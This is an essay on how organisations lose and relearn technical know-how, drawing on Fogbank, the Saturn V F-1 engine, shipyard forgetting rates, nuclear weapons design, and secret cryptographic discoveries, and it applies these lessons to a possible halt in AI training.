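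So nobody had ever known the most important missing fact, that Fogbank needed the impurity. A retired technician could have told the new team to purify the material the old way, which would have preserved the impurity by accident, but could not have explained why. Fuller records would have helped only if the team had copied every step, including those that looked like flaws. The British navy made a similar mistake when it replaced lemons with limes, but took about half a century to discover it. NNSA was producing good Fogbank again by the spring of 2008, about a year after it found the bad batches, and by then its engineers understood the material better than the people who had first made it.

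NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had only the difficulties to be expected when starting a complex production line from nothing. It conceded that the retirements made the job harder, but said the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

The denial is fair if "recipe" means the written instructions, since the team reconstructed a process from records. But the instructions were not enough to make a usable product, and the agency set aside two years to relearn the process. It had lost some of its know-how, so Fogbank had withered in Maas's terms.

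It is harder to tell how much of the delay came from forgetting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much as the shortage of trained workers. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and concludes that the government only needed to give the work some emphasis. Both groups were answering people who cited Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads or build new facilities, so they had a motive to play down the loss, just as their opponents had a motive to exaggerate it. But GAO supports their main point, having found that the year's delay in opening the plant corresponded almost exactly to the year's delay in the warheads.

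The extra cost was $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. It spent the other $24 million on keeping the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would stay in practice. Some sources give a total of $92 million because they count the cost of the substitute twice.

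These sums cover only the overrun. The full cost of closing the old plant would also include the new building and the two years that NNSA had always expected to spend on practice. The programme took about eight years to make a usable product, but the agency spent much of that time waiting for a building or for money. The relearning probably took two or three years of serious work.

The same audit describes another material that NNSA no longer made, a plastic in the B61 bomb. Engineers first planned to reuse the plastic from old bombs, but tests showed it did not work properly under certain conditions. They spent $11 million trying to develop a better one but could not get it to hold its shape. The military then dropped the requirement that the old plastic had failed to meet, and NNSA salvaged enough of the old plastic from decommissioned bombs. An owner with a stock of old parts can sometimes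 avoid relearning how to make them, at least until the stock runs out.

The problem persists. TWZ reports that Allison Bawden of GAO told Congress in 2020 that future weapons would need explosives NNSA had not produced in quantity since 1993. The laboratories now do more to prevent such losses. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division that preserves weapons knowledge, controls access to it, and works out how to teach it to new staff.

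### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. NASA kept the engine's blueprints, contrary to a popular story that it lost them. When engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama began looking for a powerful booster for a new rocket, the Space Launch System, they took out the F-1's drawings and data and studied an engine they had in storage. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) carries NASA's account of the project.

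The drawings were not enough. Maas explains in *Technically Lost* that the original designers had worked largely by trial and error and did not fully understand some aspects of the engine's performance. Many of the parts and assembly tools were also one of a kind, and modern off-the-shelf parts could not replace them.

The drawings may also have differed from the engine that workers built. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* calls the blueprints incomplete and describes a gap between them and the engine, which had more than 400 major parts. 3D Systems sells the scanning technology used to close such gaps, so it has an interest in making this one sound large. Maas reports that all the original design documents survived. Both could be right, because a complete set of design drawings might not record every adjustment workers made on the factory floor.

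NASA also had little experience with engines like the F-1, which burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The engines its staff knew best, such as the Space Shuttle's, burned hydrogen. Engineers in Russia and at SpaceX were still building kerosene engines, so the gap was local.

The team started with the gas generator, which burns a little of the fuel to drive the engine's main pump. In flight, that pump delivered almost three tons of propellant a second. The generator was small enough to test at Marshall, and engineers often design this part first because it helps determine the size of the whole engine. The team removed one generator from the stored engine and another, in almost perfect condition, from an engine owned by the Smithsonian museum in Washington. They cleaned the parts and scanned them with patterned light to make three-dimensional computer drawings. They then made the new parts they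 needed by melting metal with a laser, and adapted a test stand to hold the generator.

In January 2013, NASA engineers fired the gas generator from an F-1 engine, producing about 31,000 pounds of force. According to NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center*, modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, in a form better suited to computer models. NASA later tested a 3D-printed gas generator on the same stands.

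The Bulgarians who captured Byzantine siphons in 812 apparently got no use out of them. NASA learned much more from its old hardware, because its engineers already knew how rocket engines work and had both the original drawings and the tools to measure every part. Working specimens are therefore much more useful to people with a strong general grasp of the field.

In 2013 a NASA team fired one component of the F-1, but nobody rebuilt a whole engine, so Maas overstates the work in writing that NASA had to re-engineer almost the entire F-1. The team wanted data for a modernised version that two companies were proposing, but NASA has since flown the Space Launch System with solid-fuel boosters instead. The project showed that a small team could recover an important part of the engine forty years after it last flew. It did not show how long the complete engine would have taken or what it would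 have cost.

Private companies have also forgotten their own recipes. *Technically Lost* reports that McDonald's changed the formula of its special sauce in 1991, lost track of the original, and had to recreate it with a supplier in 2004. When Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, the exact chemistry was effectively lost until a group of enthusiasts called the Impossible Project re-engineered it.

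Maas uses these cases to list conditions that make modern technology easy to lose: secrecy, a design reached by trial and error, dependence on tacit knowledge or custom-made parts, and a long break in production. He is struck that the skills and factories can decay in little more than a decade. But people remember these examples because somebody wanted the product back and had trouble making it again. Companies that restarted an old production line without difficulty attract no attention, so the cases show that such losses happen, but not how often.

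### Measuring how fast factories forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in ordinary production, where they can track output and working hours over several years. They start from the learning curve, which describes how workers need less time per unit as they make more units. A common rule of thumb is that labour per unit falls by about 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles. The simplest form of the rule assumes that experience never fades, so a ship finished five years ago counts as much as one finished last week.

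Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They used monthly records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. More than a dozen yards built over 2,700 of them to nearly the same design, which makes it unusually easy to compare one yard or month with another. For each yard, the researchers calculated a stock of experience as follows:

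experience this month = (retention rate × experience last month) + output this month

A retention rate of 1 would mean the yard forgot nothing. The researchers looked for the rate that best explained each yard's output, given its labour and equipment. Their results implied that yards kept only about 75 per cent of their experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have about 3 per cent of its experience left after a year.

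They also found that yards which started later were more productive from the beginning, so some knowledge must have passed between yards. But once a yard was running, it seemed to gain nothing further from what the others were learning.

Peter Thompson re-examined the same ships in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found much slower forgetting, roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. The gap between the estimates shows how hard it is to separate forgetting from everything else that affects a shipyard's output. For example, if managers move good workers to another type of vessel, productivity falls in a way that looks like forgetting.

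C. Lanier Benkard reached a similar figure for a different industry in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built about 250 of these, and Benkard had data on the labour used to build them. Production fell from around 40 a year in the mid-1970s to fewer than ten in 1978, and the labour needed for each aircraft rose again. The simple learning curve cannot explain the rise, because Lockheed's cumulative output was still growing. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost 39 per cent of its experience a year, or about 4 per cent a month. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

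The table shows how much experience would remain after a factory closes if it had built up the equivalent of 100 units. It uses Benkard's rate, which is at the low end of these estimates, and the rate from the first Liberty ship study.

| Time idle | Experience left at 39% a year | Experience left at 25% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61 units | 3 units |
| 5 years | 8 units | practically none |
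| 10 years | less than 1 unit | practically none |

Cost rises by a smaller factor than experience falls. Under the 20 per cent rule, a factory that drops from 100 units of experience to 61 needs about 17 per cent more labour for the next unit. After five years at the low rate, it needs a little over twice as much. After ten years, it needs roughly as much as it did for its first unit, which took about 4.4 times as much labour as the hundredth. At the high rate, labour per unit has tripled after one year.

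An ordinary factory that loses all its accumulated experience can still make its product, but at a higher cost. The first Liberty ships took far more labour than later ones, but the yards finished them, often with workers who had never built a ship before. The depreciation rates measure how efficiently an organisation makes something it can already make, not the chance that it has lost something it needs to make a usable product at all, like the impurity in Fogbank.

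Applying the rates to ten idle years is also speculative, because the researchers estimated them from shipyards and a factory that were still working. A closed plant may lose the tools, suppliers and remaining staff that a plant in a slump still has, so its losses could be worse than the table implies. However, the formula applies the same rate of loss to all experience, although some of it goes into drawings and better machines that an owner can store. Those could still be useful long after the calculated experience has fallen to almost nothing.

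Fogbank illustrates both points. Y-12 had been out of full production for about a decade when the W76 programme began, so even at Benkard's rate of forgetting it would have kept around 1 per cent of its old experience. That estimate fits NNSA's belief that it would have to relearn the process, but does not show whether it would succeed. NNSA succeeded because it had some records, a pilot plant, people who knew the underlying science, and enough money to keep trying. The F-1 team also had drawings and original parts, after a gap four times as long.

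Once an organisation is back at the start of its learning curve, the formula gives almost the same result for a gap of ten years as for one of forty. The real difference could be large, because after ten years many of the people who did the work have retired but can still answer questions, while after forty most of them have died.

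## Nuclear weapons designers: whether the bomb could be uninvented

The Fogbank engineers had to relearn how to make one material for a weapon the United States still understood. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked what would happen to the bomb if everyone who knew how to design one died without training a successor. Most experts thought it was obvious that the bomb could not be uninvented. One group of American scholars wrote that nobody could undo the discovery of nuclear weapons, which they compared to the discovery of fire.

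MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that the tacit part of the knowledge might vanish if design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. A government that then wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of the method, because copying the surviving drawings and specimens would not be enough. Their evidence came from the wartime history of Los Alamos, from interviews with designers, and from the countries that built the bomb later.

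### A laboratory planned for 43 people

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists already understood the principle of the bomb well enough to teach it to new recruits in five lectures. Many thought the hard part would be producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Eugene Wigner thought designing the weapon would be easy once there was enough plutonium, so he advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, guessed in 1942 that the theoretical problems would need three experienced people and about three younger ones. The first plan for the whole laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries.

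Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical jobs that the physicists had underestimated. For example, they had expected to get one major component from the armed forces, but found that nobody made anything suitable. Plutonium from reactors also behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, so in July 1944 they had to abandon one of their designs, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

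This history shows that physics was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. The surprise about plutonium was a fact that could be stated in a sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that Los Alamos might mainly have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. Their best example of knowledge that is harder to write down comes from Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion. The laboratory's work on one problem had been too mathematical, and Taylor supplied simple intuitions about what was physically happening.

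### Judgement and testing

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos or Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The two researchers had no security clearance, so they asked about the design process and not about particular weapons.

By then designers relied on computer programs, called codes, of up to a million lines. These were the most ambitious attempt to make the designers' knowledge explicit, but the designers insisted the codes left out major pieces of physics. One said the codes explained at best 95 per cent of what happened, and sometimes only half. Designers therefore adjusted each code to fit the results of past explosions. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it, and sometimes a code gave the right answer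 and nobody knew why.

Designers had to judge which results to trust and which small changes in a weapon mattered. One of them tried to write all this down in a classified textbook and gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A recruit with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. Recruits learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. Perhaps one idea in twenty reached a nuclear test. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the number in the late 1980s at about seventy.

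The factories depended on this judgement too. Parts often got small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away would have cost too much. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers answered 150 to 200 queries a month for each type of weapon about whether a particular defect mattered.

The designers had a motive to stress the importance of judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and could argue that only testing kept their judgement sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to claim that their codes were sufficient. I find this fairly convincing, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly efficient weapons with little margin for error. The interviews are much weaker evidence about bulkier, simpler bombs, which leave more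 room for error.

The laboratories had also been through a short halt, a voluntary US pause in testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older staff recalled that people came to trust the codes more during the pause, especially younger people whose senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, an explosion revealed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. The skills did not die out in three years, but people became overconfident and could not discover this until they tested again.

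### Copying somebody else's bomb

The Soviet Union came close to testing whether a country with written information could easily build a bomb once it had the fissile material. In 1945 Soviet intelligence obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the stolen information had done little to reduce the experimental work.

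Britain had information about the bomb and about twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, with much help from Fuchs, who remembered the work unusually well because he had been spying on it. But they often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 officials had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British also gave up on copying the American bomb exactly, because they feared an accident while the crew assembled it in flight.

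MacKenzie and Spinardi collected the dates of these programmes. As far as they could tell, every later country took longer than the United States had.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
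| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 |

MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate from the table's dates how long it takes to design a bomb, because each country also had to produce fissile material, and the countries differed in wealth and urgency. They also admit that two facts count against a strong version of their theory. The first test of every foreign programme seems to have worked, though most of these programmes had little personal contact with earlier designers. Three of the four later countries also moved from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

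Livermore makes a cleaner comparison, because its staff could use American fissile material and read the files from Los Alamos. The laboratory opened in 1952, and its first two tests failed the next year. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore's first successful test came in 1955. Dennis calls this an excellent example of how hard it is to build nuclear weapons without the right experience. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and experienced designers might also have failed with its unusual designs.

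Later cases also suggest that a design or equipment is not enough to build a bomb, though they have similar complications. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq spent heavily on specialised foreign equipment from the 1970s but had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also did a lot of damage.

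Even if the uninvention argument is right, the American record suggests a rough limit to the delay. A country that lost all its tacit knowledge would be back where the United States was in 1942, except that it would know the bomb was possible. The United States took three years from there, so a rich government working openly and at full speed might lose only a few years. A poorer country working in secret could take far longer, as Iraq did. MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope for disarmament rests largely on this kind of case. They thought rebuilding might take so much effort that inspectors and intelligence agencies, which would still be needed, would have time to notice before anyone finished.

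### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore itself produced the best evidence on the other side. In the early 1960s officials worried about which country would get the bomb next, and called this unknown country the "Nth country". In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public information. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the surviving documents. Government censors have removed most of the technical content from them.

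The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. Their goal was a weapon powerful enough to affect a small country's foreign relations. The laboratory had expected this to take a year. It took three, though the physicists worked part-time and spent about three person-years in total.

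In April 1967 Dobson and Selden submitted their final design for a "hypothetical test", in which experienced staff assessed it on paper. They then toured government agencies, presenting the project in the style of a television news programme. They learned whether the design was any good only after their last briefing, when James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

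This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every designer needs a long apprenticeship. Three beginners designed a basic bomb without one, and even chose a harder type than they needed to because it was more interesting. They believed the design was credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without testing.

However, nobody built the physicists' design. They assumed that their imaginary country already had workshops, explosives plants and a supply of plutonium, but this kind of practical work had caused the Soviet and British programmes much trouble. Their report was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but so were the documents behind some of those earlier efforts. The people who judged the design also had the experience that the experiment was meant to do without. A real Nth country would have had no Livermore veteran to ask,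 and might not have trusted its design without testing it.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Their ability matters less than it first appears, because a government that wanted the bomb would also pick good people. The experiment therefore suggests that the skills needed to design a crude weapon are easier to recover than the interviews imply, though it provides little evidence about the skills needed to make one.

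### What would make rebuilding easier

People who rebuild the bomb would know that it works, which the first builders did not. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against uninvention. The Soviet government made only a modest effort to build the bomb before 1945 but gave it top priority after Hiroshima. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country need not be a superpower to build one. Later builders could also save money by concentrating on approaches that had already succeeded. Dobson and his colleagues listed this knowledge among their advantages, along with the large technical literature published since the war.

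Equipment has also improved. By the mid-1990s anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Civil nuclear power and other industries also preserve some of the relevant skills. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreign experts. They mostly use their own scientists, many of whom first train abroad, often in peaceful programmes. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A ban on weapons work alone would therefore leave many people with part of the know-how.

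MacKenzie and Spinardi also allowed, in their newspaper article, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had done this to some extent. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, became well known in the 1970s for arguing that a crude bomb could be built with ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, arguing that even published procedures were unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had used them before.

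In practice, the main obstacle has been fissile material. The workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State peaked at 45,000, 15 times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The planners of the Nth Country Experiment also found that making plutonium would be the largest expense, typically estimated at $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Controls on material have therefore probably slowed would-be nuclear states more than any shortage of skill has. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves thought that uninvention would need such controls.

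### What happened after testing stopped

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, which let researchers watch one part of the know-how fade. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how this happened even though the government meant to keep the ability to test. From 1993 it required the Department of Energy to be able to resume testing within two to three years, and the department ran exercises and kept a list of retired specialists it could call back.

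In 2021 a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet that deadline. The test teams had dispersed, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los Alamos had already written that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". An underground test needs about fifteen specialities, from drilling to nuclear chemistry, and someone who knows how to combine them.

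The government lost some of its testing capability even though it was paying to keep it. It mainly lost the ability to run a test safely and learn from it. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it waived some of the usual rules, compared with five years for a test to develop a new capability. If that estimate is realistic, a country that only wanted to know whether a bomb would go off had lost much less than one that wanted to improve its designs.

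The laboratories also replaced some of what they lost. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, they now study ageing warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke, whose work Ritchie draws on, describe this as repair, in which the laboratories rebuilt their equipment and institutions and changed what they accepted as good evidence that a weapon would work. Their account complicates the uninvention argument, which can make know-how sound like a fixed stock that shrinks as people retire. An organisation with enough money can develop new know-how to do the same job.

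It is difficult to tell whether the new judgement is as good as the old without a nuclear test. When 22 current and former Los Alamos leaders discussed the laboratory's future in 1993, one warned that there would be "no shortage" of people willing to certify untested weapons. The 1958 testing pause had shown that this worry was reasonable.

Ritchie uses the American experience to argue that nuclear disarmament could be very hard to reverse. In Ritchie's account, a nuclear arsenal depends on a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. If a country only stops production, the parts of that system remain and the country can easily put them back together. Ritchie, following the researcher Zahar Koretsky, calls this weak decline. In strong decline, the parts have decayed or people have forgotten them. The distinction resembles the one Maas draws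 between senescent and withered technologies, but it includes political support as well as know-how.

After the Cold War, several parts of the American nuclear weapons program weakened at once, although nobody had decided to disarm. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers chose other careers, and safety problems closed factories. Ritchie thinks such changes would reinforce one another in a country that was disarming. As people left and the weapons lost their legitimacy, fewer politicians would be willing to pay for a standby capability.

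That is plausible but speculative, as Ritchie acknowledges, because no long-established nuclear power has ever disarmed. The United States also reversed its laboratories' decline, after Congress noticed it, commissioned several reviews, and paid for the recovery. Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed, and that a simple bomb for an aircraft would be easier to recover than a compact missile warhead.

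Some advocates of disarmament have suggested that countries could deter one another merely by staying ready to rebuild their weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes a paper by Christopher Ford, an American arms-control specialist, who doubted this would work because weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ritchie is sceptical for similar reasons. The decline in test readiness supports their doubts, but it also suggests that the most sophisticated abilities would be lost first.

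MacKenzie illustrated uninvention by imagining a world without car factories, petrol or roads, in which nobody alive had ever driven. Libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but in a sense people would have uninvented the car. Ritchie quotes this with approval. But MacKenzie added that people in this world were satisfied with some other form of transport. If they weren't, somebody would soon use the books to learn about engines.

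### What carries over to AI

AI know-how is much less secret than nuclear weapons design. American law restricts even nuclear weapons information that a private researcher works out independently, which is why the Nth Country physicists needed security clearances for a project based on public sources. The basic methods of deep learning are public. The main exception is what the leading companies learn from their largest training runs, and that knowledge would be the most likely to be lost if a halt scattered their staff.

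The United States had between fifty and eighty experienced bomb designers, whereas thousands of people in rival companies and countries know how to train neural networks. The designers are better compared with the people who have made the main decisions in the largest training runs, who are presumably far fewer. But their replacements could come from the large field of people who train neural networks, as weapons programmes have drawn on civil nuclear power. A halt that allowed smaller models would keep people in that field practising.

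Trials are also much easier to run in AI, at least on a small scale. A nuclear test consumed scarce material, took months to prepare and attracted political attention, so designers got few chances to learn from their mistakes. Somebody rebuilding AI could learn a lot from thousands of small experiments, as the Hugging Face team did, without needing a huge data centre. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks. A halt would aim to prevent training runs of that size, which are the closest thing in AI to a full nuclear test.

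AI engineers also get faster feedback than weapons designers did. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and designers often got only an overall result that several theories could explain. Engineers training a model can watch its error as they go and restart from a checkpoint, so lost skill in running the training process should be quicker to recover than lost skill in designing weapons. Fast feedback helps less in judging whether a finished model is safe or will behave as intended, since a low training error does not establish either. During a long halt, researchers could keep making predictions about models larger than any they were allowed to train, and they might become overconfident in those predictions, as the weapons staff did after 1958.

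## Secret inventions and independent rediscovery

Countries that followed the United States in building the bomb knew that it worked, but still had to make plutonium and train designers. A secret that consists mainly of an idea should be easier to rediscover, because anybody with the right background might think of it. To measure how long such a secret lasts, historians need to know when insiders made the discovery and when outsiders did. Governments and companies seldom release the insiders' date, but they have done so for two advances in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers.

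### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. This was difficult for armed forces, which had to distribute huge numbers of keys safely. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication obviously needed a shared secret, so nobody looked for a way to do without one.

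Ellis changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unnamed author suggested that the person receiving a telephone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it and recover the speech. The two callers needed no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and proved within a few minutes that they could in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970. It relied on impossibly large look-up tables, so GCHQ still needed a practical method.

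Clifford Cocks devised a method of non-secret encryption in November 1973. His *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973) explains it in about a page. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and openly sends the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N, and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily reverse this, but an eavesdropper would have to work them out from N, which takes far too long when the primes are large.

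For example, if the primes are 3 and 5, N is 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 15th power, which gives 32,768, divides by 15, and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver uses the primes to calculate that the message leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 5. The only number below 15 that fits is 2.

Two months later their colleague Malcolm Williamson described another method, which passed the message back and forth three times, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). He then thought of a simpler one, in which two people agree publicly on a base number and a large divisor. Each picks a secret number, raises the base to that power, divides by the divisor, and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get the same result, which they can use as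 a key without ever having sent it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. They knew nothing of GCHQ's work, according to the American government's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In November they published the same key exchange as Williamson's. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the method now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died.

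The dates of the secret work come from GCHQ itself, but outsiders have generally accepted them, including Diffie, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. GCHQ later released two of Ellis's papers from 1970, The Aperiodical reported in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. The claim for Williamson's key exchange is the weakest, because he wrote it up only in August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman's conference paper. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier but cites no earlier document.

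The two groups also made somewhat different discoveries. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the academics also invented digital signatures, which let people prove that a message came from them. Ellis does not claim in his history that GCHQ invented these. Schneier also argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without seeing what it was for, but this goes too far, since Ellis started from the problem of distributing keys. Schneier adds that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the American STU-III telephone, appeared only in the 1980s. The secret work apparently had little practical effect until outsiders had repeated it.

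### Differential cryptanalysis

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in about 1974, and the American government adopted it in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for the design of its S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the data in each of the cipher's 16 rounds. Many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in the tables.

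Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described a new way to attack ciphers similar to DES. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a known way. Both are encrypted with the same key, so comparing them cancels some of the key's effect. The cipher's substitution tables, called S-boxes, turn certain input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. For one input difference, an even spread would give two of the 32 possible input pairs to each of the 16 output differences, but eight pairs produce the same one. By collecting many pairs of messages, an attacker can use such biases to work out the key.

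Biham and Shamir broke a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in under two minutes on a personal computer. Their first attack on the full cipher was slightly slower than trying every key. But when they replaced the S-boxes with random ones, DES became very easy to break, which suggested that its designers had known about the attack.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team knew the technique by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, the team kept the technique secret because it would work against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage if it were published.

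Outsiders could study the finished cipher all this time. Researchers at Stanford had deduced several of the rules behind the S-boxes by 1976, but without knowing about the attack, they could not tell what the rules were for. Public researchers came close to rediscovering the attack in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a Japanese cipher.

The insiders missed things too. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less data. Coppersmith recalls that the IBM team had not used the design rule that would have best protected DES against it. Ellis says GCHQ had not anticipated the "knapsack" method, one of the early public schemes, though it turned out to be insecure.

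### How long these secrets lasted

| Discovery | Secret work | Public equivalent | Gap | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to nearly 3 years | 1997 |
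| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | about 16 years | 1994 |

The first three rows are best counted as one case, because Cocks and Williamson, and later Rivest's group, moved quickly to practical methods once they knew that public-key cryptography was possible. Cocks and Williamson learned this from Ellis's proof, and Rivest's group learned it from Diffie and Hellman's paper. So the table contains two secrets, which outsiders took roughly six and sixteen years to find.

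Even this small sample is biased towards discoveries that did not stay secret. Ellis explains that cryptographers are normally allowed to reveal their work only after secrecy clearly brings no further benefit. Often that means after outsiders have found the same thing. Suppose an agency made ten secret discoveries in 1974 and outsiders have since found four of them. Historians could calculate the average time between discovery and rediscovery for those four, but they would not know that the other six existed.

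Some such secrets may remain. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* relates that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since the 1970s, and Coppersmith chose not to answer. His silence doesn't prove that such secrets exist, since someone bound by secrecy might say nothing either way. But if they do, the true average could be much longer than the table suggests. Outside cryptography, nobody has recovered the recipe for Greek fire with certainty.

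Very short gaps may also be missing, because an agency has little reason to announce that it was a few weeks ahead of a published paper. Their absence could bias the average in the other direction, but it would matter less than the absence of secrets that have already lasted fifty years.

### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton believed that independent discovery was the normal pattern in science. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 examples in 1922, including Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus. Merton collected 264, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later found 1,434. Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention. In his view, a genius like Newton makes alone the discoveries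 that many lesser scientists would eventually have made between them.

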